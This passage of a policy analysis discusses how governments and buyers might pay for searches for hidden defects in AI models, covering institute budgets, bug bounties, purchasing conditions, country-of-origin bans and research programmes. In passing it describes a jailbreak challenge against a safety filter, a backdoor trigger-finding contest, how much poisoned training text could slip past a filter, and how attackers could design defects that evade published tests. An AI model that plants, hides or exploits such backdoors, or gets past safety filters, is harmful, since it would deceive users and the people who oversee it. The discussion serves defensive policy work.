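Britain's science ministry allotted the AI Security Institute £66 million for 2025–26 and planned £60 million a year from then until 2030 (DSIT, 2025). In October 2026 the government added £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If the institute spread the new money over the three financial years from April 2027, it would have about £100 million a year. Hidden defects are only part of its work, which also covers cyberattacks and other dangerous abilities.

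The American counterpart, long known as CAISI, is much smaller. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards. A letter from U.S. House members (2026) gives its latest budget as $10 million, out of $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement. NIST (2026) has asked to raise the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million for 2027. In June, a House committee approved a bill that would authorise $20 million a year, though Congress would still have to provide the money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, said this was too little and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. Subsidising one test for each of six developers in the example would cost $3.7 million, more than a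 third of the $10 million budget.

Besides its funding problems, the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its staff now work under a new name that refers to "Super Intelligence" and answer informally to a White House office. An institute that keeps its findings private can still warn the developer concerned, but other developers and buyers learn nothing from it, and informing them is the main reason to fund it publicly.

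### What bounties buy

A bounty pays outsiders for each flaw they report. In a 2013 study, Matthew Finifter, Devdatta Akhawe and David Wagner found that over three years Google paid about $580,000 for 501 flaws in its Chrome browser, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 in Firefox. Each scheme cost roughly as much as one full-time security researcher and supplied about a quarter of the flaws the company fixed.

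Kiran Sridhar and Ming Ng estimated in 2021, using data from the HackerOne platform, that raising a bounty by 10% attracts only 1–2% more valid reports. Many of the people who look for flaws seem to care more about reputation or experience than about money.

Sorting the reports also takes a lot of work. The platform Bugcrowd said in 2015 that of the 37,227 reports it had received, 7,958 were valid and new, including 729 that were high priority. AI has made this worse by making it easy to write false reports that look plausible. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bounty in January 2026 after the share of genuine reports fell from more than 15% to under 5%.

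AI developers have run their own bounties, though mostly not for hidden defects. OpenAI's first scheme, in 2023, paid for flaws in the company's software and excluded the behaviour of its models. In early 2025 Anthropic invited the public to get past a new safety filter. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it, and four got through all eight levels. Anthropic paid $55,000, or about $15 an hour for skilled work. Participants knew exactly which questions the model was supposed to refuse, so everyone could see when an attempt had succeeded.

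Someone looking for a backdoor has no such list and needs the model's files to run most available scanners. The bounty would also have to be very large. In the running example, the test finds a defect in 0.6% of models, so an outsider who spends $1 million testing a model would need a bounty of about $167 million to break even on average. A developer that expects to lose only $100 million from the defect won't offer that. Browser bounties work because browsers contain many flaws, so a competent searcher can expect to find some.

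The payer must also be able to check that a reported defect is real. In a 2023 contest, organisers planted backdoors in a language model, told participants what harmful text each one produced, and asked them to find the triggers. Narek Maloyan and colleagues reported that the best entrants almost always found inputs that produced the harmful text. But they scored only about 0.16 out of 1 for recovering the planted triggers, no better than someone who submitted random sentences of a similar kind. It could make sense to reward both kinds of find, since either input produces harmful text. A secret loyalty is harder to verify, because no single answer from the model proves it and the developer can dispute a statistical pattern. An employee of the developer could also plant a defect and have a friend collect the reward.

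A bounty could still work for open-weight models if the rules were narrow. The payer could require an input that reliably makes the model do one of a list of harmful things when similar inputs don't, and an independent body could judge the submissions. For everything else, it makes more sense to pay people to search, whether or not they find anything. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which scored companies on their safety promises, did not count a bug bounty as external red teaming (organised attempts by outsiders to make a model misbehave). That seems right, because a bounty doesn't ensure that anyone looks for a particular defect.

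### Making a search a condition of sale

A large buyer can require a search without passing a law. In the example, suppose a government offers a contract only if the developer runs the original test and repairs the model after an alarm. Repairing the model after an alarm costs the developer about $9.2 million more on average than releasing it anyway, so the contract must bring in more than that in profit. With the improved test, the developer would repair the model after an alarm even without the contract, and a profit of $0.62 million would be enough to make it test.

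Contracts of that size exist. Banerjee and Aarne cite a rise in the potential value of the US Defense Department's AI contracts from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. Other customers benefit if the developer sells them the same model, but less so if it builds a special version for the government, as Anthropic did in 2025.

A buyer can also demand provenance records showing where each batch of training data came from and when, which model wrote any synthetic data, what filters the developer applied, and who approved the release. A digital fingerprint would let the buyer check that it received the model the records describe. Such records help investigators trace a defect afterwards and make it riskier for an insider to tamper with the data. They don't prove that a model is sound, since a poisoned web page can have an accurate entry.

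Requiring a good data filter instead would not be enough. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, with a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text. An attacker could still get enough poisoned text past it with 287 million poisoned tokens, or 0.00029% of the total. A buyer would also have to settle for less than full training records, because storing a snapshot of the model at every step would take an enormous amount of space.

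Experience in other fields suggests that purchasing rules can spread good practice, but that buyers must check compliance. Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel found in 2014 that when Californian cities required green standards for their own buildings, private builders nearby adopted the standards more often. The Pentagon let contractors vouch for their own computer security, and its inspector general reported in 2019 that they were not consistently applying the required controls. The department has since begun to require outside assessments for some contracts.

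Government buyers of AI don't yet have a standard test to specify. Reese hopes some organisation will become an "Underwriters Lab" for AI models, which could assess what vendors offer. Two other bills that the House committee approved in June would have NIST develop voluntary methods for documenting models and tracking their flaws. A purchasing department could require vendors to use either method in its contracts.

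### Barring models by country of origin

The simplest purchasing rule is a ban. The House chairmen who investigated Chinese open-weight models recommend keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. In a report published by the House Homeland Security Committee and China Select Committee, they found that the models' behaviour can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. They compare the models to telephone equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers kept buying because it was cheaper and worked. Congress later had to provide almost $5 billion to remove that equipment.

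That comparison overstates the cost of waiting, at least for users like DoorDash, which could drop most of its Chinese models far faster than a carrier can replace its masts. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, has asked lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, arguing that industries of all kinds benefit from their lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Its members sell and use software, so they have an interest in cheap models.

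A buyer can't tell from a model's cost or origin whether that particular model is sound. Suppose 3% of Chinese models and 1% of American models had a hidden defect. A Chinese model that passed the improved test would have about a 1.2% chance of a defect, slightly more than an untested American model. An American model that passed would have a 0.4% chance. A ban on Chinese models that lets untested American models through therefore achieves less than testing everything. The ban could also reduce scrutiny if it drove buyers from models whose files anyone can examine to closed ones.

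The case for a ban is stronger where the buyer fears a foreign intelligence service. Such an attacker can study the published tests and design a defect that passes them, so the 60% detection rate would be too optimistic. A narrow ban for military and other sensitive work is reasonable until someone shows that tests can catch such defects. For ordinary federal work, requiring the same tests and records from every supplier would do more good than a ban.

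### Four proposals from Banerjee and Aarne

Banerjee and Aarne would have the American government do four things, and the evidence for them varies a good deal.

Banerjee and Aarne first propose government red teams. Intelligence staff would try to break into developers' systems, and private specialists would try to poison models in a copy of the training set-up. One or two companies would volunteer at first, and by the third year the exercises could become compulsory for firms with large federal contracts. The precedent is a 1997 exercise in which a government team exposed serious weaknesses in military networks using only publicly available tools. The proposed exercises would test how hard it is to plant a defect, which matters most for attacks by insiders and spies. They would help buyers less, because the results would be secret. Banerjee and Aarne also admit that they don't know how best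 to imitate the poisoning of web data.

The second proposal is a set of voluntary NIST standards with three levels. The lowest would protect against about ten experienced attackers with $1 million, and the highest against a state assigning 1,000 people and close to $1 billion to the attack. Voluntary standards cost little, but a developer that gains nothing from security has no reason to follow them. They would have more effect if government contracts required suppliers to reach a specified level.

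Third, they want a centre where developers and security agencies share information about attacks, with protection from competition law. If one developer found poisoned pages on a public website, the others could remove them the same day. But Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn showed in a 2003 model that firms which share security information tend to free-ride on one another's spending unless something rewards them for contributing. A sharing centre therefore can't replace a duty to search or a subsidy for searching.

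Banerjee and Aarne's fourth proposal, new government research programmes, has the most support. One programme would follow TrojAI and set teams that plant defects against teams that look for them. Others would cover the security of computing centres and ways to use a model safely without trusting it. They suggest that developers give these researchers access to their models and data, which would address the biggest gap TrojAI left.

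They base all this on the claim that market incentives alone are unlikely to lead anyone to pay for the necessary work. That is probably right for research, which benefits every developer, but too broad if it means that companies will do nothing. Microsoft paid for its own scanner, and a developer that bears more than about 10.2% of the harm would buy the improved test without help.

### Displaced spending and wrong bets

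Because of that last group, public money might replace some private spending. If three of six developers would have bought the test anyway, half of the $3.7 million in subsidies leads to no extra tests. The other half leads to three extra tests, worth about $32 million to society, so some waste is tolerable.

Studies disagree about how much private research spending public grants displace. DSIT says that each pound of public research spending draws in an average of £2 from companies, but that figure covers all kinds of research, and the ministry was presenting its own budget. Scott Wallsten found in 2000 that small American firms cut their own research spending by about a dollar for each dollar of federal grant. Sabrina Howell found in 2017 that early grants from the US Energy Department roughly doubled a small firm's chance of later raising venture capital. Governments can limit displacement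 by funding what no company would, such as a large shared set of clean models. A public institute that tests models before release could require the developer's own results first, so that the developer can't leave the testing to the institute.

Officials may also back the wrong methods. TrojAI's rules excluded detectors that inspected a model's training data or needed a person's judgement. Yet the teams that succeeded in Anthropic's later hidden-aim exercise were made up of people who had the training data. IARPA had a good reason to exclude the data, since a government that buys a finished model seldom gets it. But as a result, researchers worked for years on the harder version of the problem. The programme also began with image recognition and reached large language models only in its later years.

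An agency can hedge by paying several teams with different approaches and testing all of them on models they haven't seen. In TrojAI, combining detectors from different teams gave better results than combining several from the same team, although the combinations varied in how well they worked on new models.
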